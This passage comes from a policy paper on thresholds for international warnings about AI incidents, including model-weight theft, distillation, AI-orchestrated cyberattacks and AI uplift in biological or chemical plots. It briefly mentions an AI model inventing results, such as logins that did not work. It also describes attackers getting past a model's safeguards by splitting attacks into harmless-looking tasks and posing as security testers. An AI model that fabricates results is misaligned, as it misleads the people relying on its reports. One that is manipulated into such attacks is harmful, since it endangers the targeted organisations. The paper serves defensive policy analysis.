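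A trigger that requires harm is therefore almost useless for theft, and SB 53 has this flaw because it requires that someone be hurt first. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify acting before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Weight theft almost always meets the last condition, and it meets the first while the thief is still copying the weights. Whether severe harm is likely depends on the model and the thief, and the theft of a chatbot from 2023 would hardly meet that condition.

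Even so, Gomez and colleagues would escalate every theft of weights automatically, though none of the ten incidents they used to test their criteria was a theft. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is just as broad. It lists unauthorised copying of weights first in a proposed common definition of a critical incident, and would allow about 72 hours to report it. The case for warning before harm is sound, but it doesn't justify requiring notification of every theft.

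### How much must the thief have taken, and how sure must officials be?

Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes, and a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in about four and a half hours. Copying at a hundredth of that speed, to avoid setting off an alarm, would take about 18 days.

The duty to warn should cover any copying that the developer has not managed to stop, and any finished theft of enough weights to run or rebuild the model. Requiring the theft of complete weights would be too narrow, even though half a model usually won't run. A thief who copies slowly could have half the file by the ninth day before any duty applied, and a warning could do the most good during those nine days, because the country that hosts the receiving server could still seize it. The thief may also have taken the missing half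 earlier from another machine. If the thief has only an encrypted file and no key, the event is a near miss and an informal alert is enough.

Proving that model weights were stolen may take weeks, but officials can act without proof. In the earlier worked example, the government should warn other states once the risk of harm passes 2 per cent. Suppose investigators think there is a 30 per cent chance that someone copied the weights, and a 20 per cent chance that a thief would use them to cause the harm. The combined risk is 6 per cent, so the government should warn. If the chance of theft is only 5 per cent, the combined risk is 1 per cent, and the government should keep investigating.

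The danger also depends on who has the copy. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights considered a range of attackers, who would probably use a copy very differently. An intelligence service has the computers to run a frontier model and good reasons to keep its copy secret. A criminal group might struggle to run the model but could sell it or post it online. Investigators often identify the thief last, though, so the thief's identity should affect whom a government warns and how much it tells them, but not whether it gives a warning.

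### Stolen models and open models

Some very capable models are available to everyone. A model is open when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and China now leads in such models, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. If a thief steals a closed model that is no more dangerous than the best open one, the theft may be a commercial disaster for the developer but gives the thief no new power to hurt anyone. What matters is the difference:

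added danger = harm possible with the stolen model − harm possible with the best open model

Officials should compare the two models without their safeguards. A company that sells access to a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Someone who has the weights avoids the monitoring and the bans, and can often remove the refusals with some further training. A model that refuses to help customers break into computers may therefore still be very good at helping a thief do it.

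In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is six months, someone who steals today's best closed model gets a lead of about six months over people who rely on open models. The added danger shrinks as open models catch up, so a warning five months after the theft would help little. The theft of a year-old model may add no danger.

This estimate can be too low for two reasons. Developers have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell, and most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on such a model. An open model can also match a closed one on most tasks but lag in a single dangerous ability, for instance because its developer left virology papers out of the training data.

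Unlike theft, open release also gives defenders the model. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help with its defence. ORF Middle East explains that a company can run an open model on its own machines and so keep sensitive material in-house. If a thief keeps a stolen model secret, defenders can neither use nor study it.

Officials can't test two models against each other in the first hours after a theft, but they may have earlier results, since developers test their models against capability thresholds. A US executive order of June 2026 also told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement that would give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, mainly for cybersecurity. The GCSP commentary would identify the most powerful models by their training computation, at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations or more, together with abilities well beyond the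 previous state of the art. For theft, it is better to compare the stolen model with those that are openly available.

Where test results are missing, states could presume that any unreleased model, and any closed model released in the past twelve months, is more dangerous than existing open models until tests show otherwise. Open models probably trail closed ones by less than twelve months at present, so this rule would cause a few needless warnings. Officials would have to revise the period as the gap changes.

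### A hidden recorder and an authorised break-in

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a theft does no visible damage and a victim has many reasons to keep quiet. Two security cases from the autumn of 2026 help show at what point a state should have to notify others.

On 30 September OpenAI found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a conference-room television, and on 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI on the engineer's computer, many about possible trade secrets,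 according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Jury selection begins on 20 January.

Even if the prosecutors are right, a trigger for weight theft would not cover this case. Plans recorded at a meeting might help a rival build a better model, but they don't give it a model it can run. The same goes for the trade secrets that a former Google engineer, charged by the US Justice Department in 2024, allegedly passed to two Chinese companies.

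The OpenAI case also shows why a duty to notify should not require the sender to say who was responsible. In October prosecutors alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family and said that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets on which the engineer's wife and son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. By 24 November the judge had granted bail and said that "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Had the United States warned other governments in October of a Saudi operation, it might have had to retract the warning within weeks.

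The other case began as a test by Cathedral, a security startup working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents never reached weights or source code, that it cut off their access the same day, and that Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security.

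Real criminals with the same access would not have obtained a model either, so a formal notification would be excessive. But they might have found logins or names that would help them get closer to one. Informal alerts should start when an intruder reaches a system that stores the weights or the keys to them. Cathedral's agents got in through other companies' software, which rival developers may also use, but ordinary cybersecurity channels can handle that risk.

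### Does distillation count as theft?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can put millions of questions to a strong model and train its own on the answers without having the weights. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. They said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

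Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls this "theft via distillation" in a remark quoted by Just Security. The same label appears in OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated database entry that does not represent the OECD's official view. The US agencies were more careful, describing distillation itself as legitimate but objecting to the misuse of accounts, the use of proxies to disguise requests and the evasion of providers' controls. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

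There is some reason to call distillation "theft". CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider it "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and a distilled model could gain a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards. But distillation is a poor trigger for an emergency warning because there is no clear event to report. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, and a busy corporate customer can produce some of the same signals. A company can even buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which is harder to block than direct requests, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

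A distilled model also differs from a stolen copy, which is exactly as good as the original from the first day. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). There is also no server that a foreign government could seize to stop the danger from spreading.

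Distillation should therefore not trigger a notification of theft. Just Security proposes a phased response using existing US legal powers, which suits a dispute that has gone on for about two years. If a distilled model turns out to have a dangerous new ability, states can consider a warning about that ability, however the developer trained the model.

### When the suspect is a government

The distillation dispute shows how a government can warn others about a rival. In spring 2026, a State Department cable asked American diplomats to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the September advisory was public and listed which American models each company had targeted. Two days later, it was on the website of WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, in *China-Based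 AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), with a marking that allows anyone to share it.

The theft of a frontier model would be harder to warn other states about. Suppose American investigators suspect that Chinese intelligence has copied one, and the United States has agreed to notify China of such thefts. A full warning would reveal to the suspected thief what the investigators know. The US government could instead warn only its allies, who could look for the copy on their own servers and prepare for attacks. But if a criminal group has the model instead, China would be unprepared for a danger it had been promised a warning about.

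It could also **warn everyone in general terms**. It might say that an unauthorised copy of a model with advanced hacking abilities may exist, and recommend precautions, without naming the developer, the suspect or the method of detection. This would still alert the thief and might attract buyers for the copy. It would also be too vague to help anyone find the server.

A state could delay the warning while police try to seize the stolen copy. A short delay is reasonable, but a government that would rather not disclose the theft could claim for months that it is still investigating.

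A combination of the three seems best. The victim's government would immediately tell any state whose help it needs to recover the copy, unless that state is the suspect. It would send the general warning to everyone else, including the suspect, within 72 hours, even if the investigation was continuing. By then a competent thief has probably made more copies, so secrecy protects less than on the first day. The suspected government may also find the warning useful. Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the GCSP commentary. Both governments would want to know if such a group had obtained a model.

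Sceptics will object that no state will disclose such a theft, and a duty to notify probably won't change that when the government is confident that nobody else will find out. The United States was willing to publicise distillation, but those accusations blamed Chinese companies, whereas admitting that a model was stolen would expose a failure of American security. A duty has a better chance of working when the government needs foreign police to seize a server or fears what the thief will do. If hackers used a stolen American model against a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators might recognise the model and suspect the United States. An American denial would be much harder to believe if the government first disclosed the theft after the attack, although an earlier warning would not prove its innocence.

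## When does an AI-enabled cyberattack call for a warning?

Most hackers can attack with AI that anyone can rent or download, so they don't need to steal a frontier model. Artex, a free program released in July 2026, directs commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it by the autumn. If states had to warn each other about every attack that involved AI, they would send so many warnings that nobody would read them.

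### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but had exploited no new weaknesses. Their tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. About a week later the NCSC sounded more worried in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two posts are compatible, since the earlier one describes attacks that have happened and the later one is about what frontier models can now do.

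Japan's figures show how many warnings a loose criterion would produce. Companies there reported 830 breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, 2026). Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives no count.

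A trigger that covered all 830 cases would have required Japan to warn other states about 52 times a day. Raising the threshold to a million people affected would have left 22 warnings in total, still more than one a day. Most of those warnings would have been useless, because a foreign government can do little about a customer list that has already leaked.

The FBI's public notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reports that "largely automated" campaigns had hit several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. The notice names no victims or culprits, but it lists about 100 internet addresses that attackers had used and explains how to recognise Artex. Foreign governments can read it too. For a broad wave of ordinary attacks, a public notice works better than a diplomatic message, because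 the people who have to fix the weaknesses mostly work for companies.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. It concluded with high confidence that the users belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries and had broken into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

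The group's human operators chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen logins and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

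Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Most of the hacking tools were standard and free. Claude made up some results, such as logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check them.

Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, told affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published a report on the case on 13 November, about two months after detecting the attack, but did not name any government it had told. When the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, it wrote only that the company had "reportedly" taken these steps. It is unclear whether the countries where the targets were located heard about the attack from another government, from Anthropic, or only from the press.

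Gomez and colleagues class a state espionage campaign of this kind as an incident that needs international coordination. Treating it as an emergency that obliges states to warn each other seems excessive, because espionage is routine and a company can warn the organisations under attack directly, without any diplomacy. It would be an emergency if the agents had reached the controls of a chemical plant, because the intruder could then have caused a disaster.

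### Effect, autonomy, speed and novelty

The best basis for a warning threshold is how much an attack disrupts services people depend on, such as hospitals, power and water. Financial losses and leaked records are easier to count but are weaker evidence of whether other states are in danger. A warning can come too late if the threshold requires a service to have stopped, so the threshold should also be met when an attacker has enough control to stop the service. Investigators can sometimes establish this before any disruption occurs.

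**Autonomy** is harder to use as a criterion. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work because it had the logs, but a victim sees only rapid requests from outside. Greater autonomy also doesn't make an attack more harmful to its victims. It matters mainly when nobody can call the attack off, for example because the operators have lost contact with their agents. The thresholds for loss of control then apply, as they do when a developer's own agents attack outsiders, as in the Hugging Face break-in. In other cases, officials should mention autonomy in the warning but not make it a condition for issuing one.

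The **speed** of an attack determines how quickly a warning has to arrive. According to an FBI alert quoted in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), some intruders using Artex gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another case, in which AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

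Suppose a campaign begins with three victims and doubles every six hours. Unless it runs out of vulnerable systems, it has 48 victims after one day and more than 12,000 after three. It would pass a threshold of 100 victims early on the second day, but if reports arrive a day late, officials would not know until the third. The rate of growth is therefore more informative than the current total. But a fast campaign against online shops is not an international emergency, so speed should determine how urgent a warning is, not whether one is due.

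Requiring **novelty** would have excluded the whole autumn wave. It would also have excluded WannaCry, because Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts in 2017 and reached some 150 countries. A new method matters most when it defeats a defence that everyone relies on, such as a common form of encryption. Such a method can justify a warning even if no one has used it in an attack yet.

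Even so, the method of an attack affects what a warning should contain. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. A warning that gave only the malware's digital fingerprint could be out of date within hours. A description of the weakness the attackers exploit, or of how they obtain logins, would stay useful for longer.

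A two-out-of-three test (still active, already abroad, inside critical infrastructure) would be too broad for cyberattacks, because hackers often strike several countries at once and continue until someone stops them. Every warning should require that the attack has disrupted an essential service or given the attackers enough control to do so. A state could then send an informal alert if the same method would probably work abroad, and a formal notification if the campaign has hit essential services in at least two states and nobody has contained it. Judging by the published figures, almost none of Japan's October breaches would qualify, because they involved leaked data.

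### What existing cyber thresholds measure

The EU's NIS2 directive, the American and British severity grades, and the United Nations norms all help officials sort serious attacks from minor ones, but only NIS2 obliges one state to warn another.

NIS2 covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must say in the early warning whether the incident could affect other countries. The authority must then inform other affected member states and the EU's cybersecurity agency "where appropriate", especially if the incident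 concerns two or more member states. The words "where appropriate" give the authority some discretion, and the duty does not extend to warning countries outside the EU.

The United States has graded cyber incidents from 0 to 5 since 2016, by their likely effect on matters such as public health and safety, national security and the economy. A Level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact. Federal agencies treat incidents at Level 3 or above as significant and coordinate their response. A Level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of the government or American lives.

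Britain sorts cyberattacks into six categories, from an attack on an individual (category 6) to a national emergency (category 1). A category 1 attack disrupts essential services for a sustained period or damages national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The category helps determine which agencies respond.

Both national scales measure domestic harm. A campaign that shut down every hospital in Iceland might rate very low on the US scale, even if the attackers were using an American company's model and the company could cut off their access. If states used these scales to decide when to warn each other, they would have to rate each attack by its effect on the worst-affected country.

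The UN norms are voluntary. A group of government experts agreed on eleven of them in 2015, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under them, states should respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, but they set no scale of severity. A 2021 report by a later group adds that an affected state should notify the state from which the attack appears to come. That state should acknowledge the notice, though doing so does not mean it accepts the accusation.

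Since 2024 the UN has also run a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts, which more than 100 states have joined. An official in one of these states can quickly look up whom to call in another. The directory includes no criteria for which attacks require a call.

### Attacks sent, attacks suffered and weaknesses found

A government may have three kinds of information to share about a cyberattack, and each needs its own threshold for mandatory reporting.

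A government may learn of an **attack coming from its own territory**, but it will often be the last to know because attackers rent or hijack machines in many countries. The FBI cautions that some addresses on its list may now belong to harmless users. A duty to warn should therefore start when a government has credible evidence of an attack, including evidence from a victim abroad, and should not assume that it monitors every computer in the country.

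A government may instead have suffered an attack that could hit others next. The European Commission detected such an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after press reports. The Commission called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign", and Politico reported that investigators had found Artex. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The EU had never before reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

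Asked about the delay, a Commission spokesperson said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. This is a fair reason not to tell the public, but a much weaker reason not to tell other governments in confidence, and the Commission may well have told some. Payroll failures at one institution would not meet a threshold for an international emergency, but a short technical alert in October could have helped other Artex targets. The FBI did not issue its alert about the tool until 13 November.

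The remaining case is a **weakness that nobody has exploited yet**. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in a single month of 2026, developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. No diplomatic channel could handle that many warnings. The software's maker should be told first anyway, since it can usually do the most to fix the flaw.

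Sending unfixed flaws to governments is also dangerous, because intelligence services collect them for their own use. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret, and China requires makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. A treaty that made rivals exchange unfixed flaws would give each side new ways to attack the other. A warning treaty should leave ordinary flaws to the existing practice, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix, and deal separately with the few that threaten everyone.

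### Why states will not report their own operations

A spy agency that warned its target would lose its access, since the target would fix the vulnerability. It would also be admitting to the hack. No plausible treaty will get a government to notify another of its own hacking, and if a treaty required this, the parties would probably learn to ignore its other requirements too.

This leaves out many of the most capable attackers. Anthropic attributes GTG-1002 to the Chinese state, and the Russian-linked group that rebuilt its malware targeted more than 20 organisations in Europe, the Middle East and other regions. The proposal for a narrow US-China channel would likewise exclude hostile acts traced to a state, which would be handled elsewhere.

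A treaty can still cover criminal attacks, which are a shared danger. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that American officials wanted to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China and to ask laboratories on both sides to share threat information. Victims can also warn third countries without knowing who is responsible, so their duty to share information about an attack should apply even when they suspect a state.

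The hardest case is an operation that spreads beyond its target. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, began in Ukraine and crippled companies around the world. Such accidents could become more likely if AI agents choose their own routes through a network. A government whose operation had spread might be willing to send technical advice on stopping the malware if it did not have to say where the malware came from, and drafters should allow this. The recipient would be suspicious, but it could test the advice on a few machines before relying on it.

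### An automated campaign against hospitals

Suppose AI agents begin exploiting a known flaw in software that hospitals use for remote access. On the first day they get into two hospitals in Ireland, which shut down their record systems. They also gain administrator control at one hospital in Britain but have not yet disrupted anything there. By the fifth day they have reached 12 hospitals across the two countries. Hospitals are diverting ambulances and surgeons have postponed operations, but nobody is known to have died. By then, an AI company has found accounts that were directing the attack.

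| Threshold | Day one | Day five |
|---|---|---|
| Essential service disrupted, or under the attacker's control | Yes, in both countries | Yes, in both countries |
| Victims in two states | Yes, but neither government knows | Yes, and both know |
| High autonomy | Unknown | Probably, from the AI company's logs |
| Fast spread | Too early to tell | Yes, doubling about every two days |
| Novel method | No | No |
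| NIS2 "significant incident" | Yes, in Ireland | Yes, in Ireland |
| British category | Probably 3 | Probably 2 |
| American scale, applied to the affected countries | Probably 3 | Probably 4 |

Ireland has no duty under NIS2 to warn Britain, which has left the EU. Each government sees only the disruption at its own hospitals, so if both waited for proof that the attack had crossed a border, neither would warn the other. An informal alert avoids this. Ireland could send one on day one because the attackers have disrupted a hospital and the same flaw exists abroad, and Britain could recognise the attack at once. The two governments would then have grounds for a formal notification to other states by day two, when the campaign might have reached four or five hospitals.

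Nobody can prove on day one that AI is involved, so a channel reserved for confirmed AI incidents could not carry this warning until nearly the end of the week. Reasonable suspicion should be enough to use the channel, for example when the intruder tries several logins a second and corrects its own failed requests. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the hospitals abroad will still have fixed a dangerous flaw.

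The AI evidence becomes more useful once the company finds the accounts, because it can close them and search for others that behave the same way. This may end the attack if the agents depend on the company's model, but it will do much less if the attackers can switch to an open model on their own machines. Taking down the attack software may not help much either. GitHub, which hosted Artex, no longer carried it after 8 October, but ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 exposed Artex control panels between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers, but it would still have been wrong to say in a warning that the danger was over because the program had gone offline.

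## When does a biological or chemical event count as AI-related?

An outbreak or a mass poisoning is dangerous whether or not the person behind it used AI, and governments already have channels for reporting such events. An AI trigger is useful only if other states learn something from it that they wouldn't learn through those channels.

### What the health and weapons treaties already require

The International Health Regulations also apply to poisonings and deliberate releases. After its first notification, a state must send details such as laboratory results, case numbers and, where possible, the source of the risk. An official could read "source" to include a chatbot that taught someone to make a poison, but the drafters had pathogens and chemicals in mind, and WHO has no authority over AI companies. A plot that police stop in time will usually fall outside the regulations. It is unusual,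 but nobody is ill and nothing is likely to spread, so it would probably satisfy only one of the four questions in Annex 2, which is too few to require notification.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban states from making or keeping these weapons. Neither obliges a state to warn others as soon as it discovers an attack or a plot by private individuals. Members of the biological convention promise to consult each other about problems, and they can complain to the UN Security Council about a suspected breach. They have also agreed to share yearly reports that cover unusual outbreaks, but the reports are not legally required and many members don't submit one.

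The chemical convention works faster. A member that is attacked or threatened with chemical weapons may ask for help from the organisation that oversees the convention. The organisation's director-general must immediately pass the request to all members, so other states would hear of an attack quickly, but only if the victim asked for help. Members must also make it a crime for anyone on their territory to produce such weapons. A government that uncovers a private plot therefore has to prosecute the plotters, but it doesn't have to tell other states.

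### What an AI label adds

A health warning covers danger that spreads from the victims or the poison. If an AI model gave the attacker real help, people with no connection to the attacker also pose a danger, because they could ask the same model the same questions. Other governments would want to look for such people.

The label also gives developers and governments a reason to act. The model's developer can close the attacker's account, search its records for similar conversations and repair the safeguard that failed. Other developers can check whether their models give the same help. If the attacker used an open model, nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded, but governments can still prepare for further attempts.

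The AI warning should be separate from the health warning. Suppose doctors suspect a deliberate outbreak on Monday and police find the attacker's conversations with a chatbot on Friday. The health ministry should notify WHO on the usual timetable, and the government should send the AI warning on Friday. If one form covered both, officials might delay the health warning until they could fill in the AI section. Neither warning should repeat the chatbot's answers to the attacker.

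### Three tests of causation

Drafters could count an event as AI-related if the attacker used AI at all, only if AI gave material help, or only if the event would not have happened without AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how existing schemes handle the question. The EU's AI Act counts indirect as well as direct harm, while California's SB 53 requires a material contribution and disregards information available elsewhere in much the same form. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes an event only if it would not have occurred without AI.

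If police arrest a man who has poisoned a dozen people, and his phone shows that he asked a chatbot 200 questions in the month before, the first test is met. But chatbots are now so common that many suspects will have used one, perhaps to translate a label or plan a journey, so a warning on that basis would give other states no useful information. To apply the second test, an expert has to compare the chatbot's answers with what the man did and what he already knew. The third test depends on what he would have done without the chatbot, which no document records.

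| Evidence | Was AI used? | Did it give material help? | Would the event have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized phones and computers | Often clear within days, if police can unlock them | Possibly, if the conversations survive | No direct evidence |
| The developer's records | Clear within hours, once someone identifies the account | Often the best evidence, after expert review | A hint, if the suspect kept failing until the model helped |
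| Laboratory analysis | Almost never | A hint, if the result seems beyond the suspect's skill | No direct evidence |
| The suspect's training, contacts and reading | No | Shows what the suspect already knew | The main evidence, but slow to gather and open to dispute |

The developer's records matter most because a suspect can delete the copy on a phone, but those records don't exist if the suspect ran an open model on a private computer. In the first days of an outbreak with no suspect, officials have only patients and laboratory results, so they can't apply any of the three tests. The first sign of a link to AI may come from a developer who notices that the outbreak resembles something a user asked about.

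The best test for a formal notification is whether the model gave material help, which should mean correct and specific help with a step the person would probably have found difficult. SB 53's exclusion of public information is slightly too broad for this purpose, because even if every fact is on the internet, a model can help by picking the correct instructions out of many false ones or by telling users what they did wrong.

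### Confidence levels

Officials will often have to decide whether AI was involved before they are sure. Gomez and colleagues therefore ask both whether AI was in the chain of causes and how confident the assessor is. Confidence is high if someone has observed AI's role, medium if that role is likely, and low if it is unclear or disputed. If the answer is yes, the case goes forward at any level of confidence. If the answer is no, the case closes only if confidence is medium or high; otherwise it stays open while investigators look for more evidence.

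The EU's Code of Practice offers a precedent for acting on incomplete evidence. Under the Code, a developer must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a serious incident, and if someone died, a suspicion is enough.

Confidence levels let a government report a suspicion without exaggerating it. A rough percentage would be better than a label such as "medium", which officials may interpret differently. A government could write, for instance, that the suspect certainly used a model, that there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the model gave material help, and that nobody knows whether he would have managed without it. If other people could get the same help today, even a 10 per cent chance might justify a formal notification, by the same arithmetic as for stolen weights. If officials know only that the suspect had a chatbot on his phone, they should start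 with an informal alert.

### How much do models help?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

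Four people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted everyone who had started the trial. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. A larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

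After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

This estimate can be used to see how rarely the strictest test of causation would be met. Suppose AI multiplies the chance of success by R, and never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded alone. Among AI users who succeed, the share who would have failed without it is then

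share = 1 − 1/R

If R is 1.42, the share is about 30 per cent, so even if investigators knew that a successful attacker had used a model, the model would probably not have been necessary. Necessity is more likely than not only if R is above 2. At 2.62, the top of the range, the share would be 62 per cent. These figures are averages for beginners doing single tasks, and a particular attacker's conversations with a model could show that it helped far more or not at all.

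The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. The participants also had an easier job than an attacker would, since they had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and some barely used it.

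The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Developers have made more recent judgements about their own models. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. These judgements are about what a model could do, so they can't establish that it helped a particular suspect. But if police find that a suspect consulted a model like these,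 they shouldn't assume from a trial of 2025 models that the help was slight.

### The alleged ricin plot in India

In early November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men over an alleged plot to poison people with ricin. Prosecutors say handlers abroad with links to Islamic State directed the men.

In the first days, investigators were still waiting for laboratory results on how lethal the substance was and didn't know how the men planned to use it, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*. An official said the doctor had not finished making it. But police had already traced the other two men through data on the doctor's phone, so they could probably have checked within days whether he had used a chatbot.

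Accounts conflict on whether the doctor used AI. Gomez and colleagues, who used the plot as a test case, found no public evidence that he had used an AI tool. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) says that he used search engines and ChatGPT for research and also followed detailed instructions from his handler. The assessment is weak evidence because it is a digest of Indian press reports drafted by the software of Indago, a technology company.

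The prosecution doesn't seem to have relied on AI in its case since. India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026, according to South First's *NIA files charges against three including Hyderabad doctor over bioterrorism conspiracy*. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) describes the charges that followed in May without mentioning AI. AI also doesn't appear in the arguments against bail that Gujarat Samachar reported in August, when a court refused to release the doctor.

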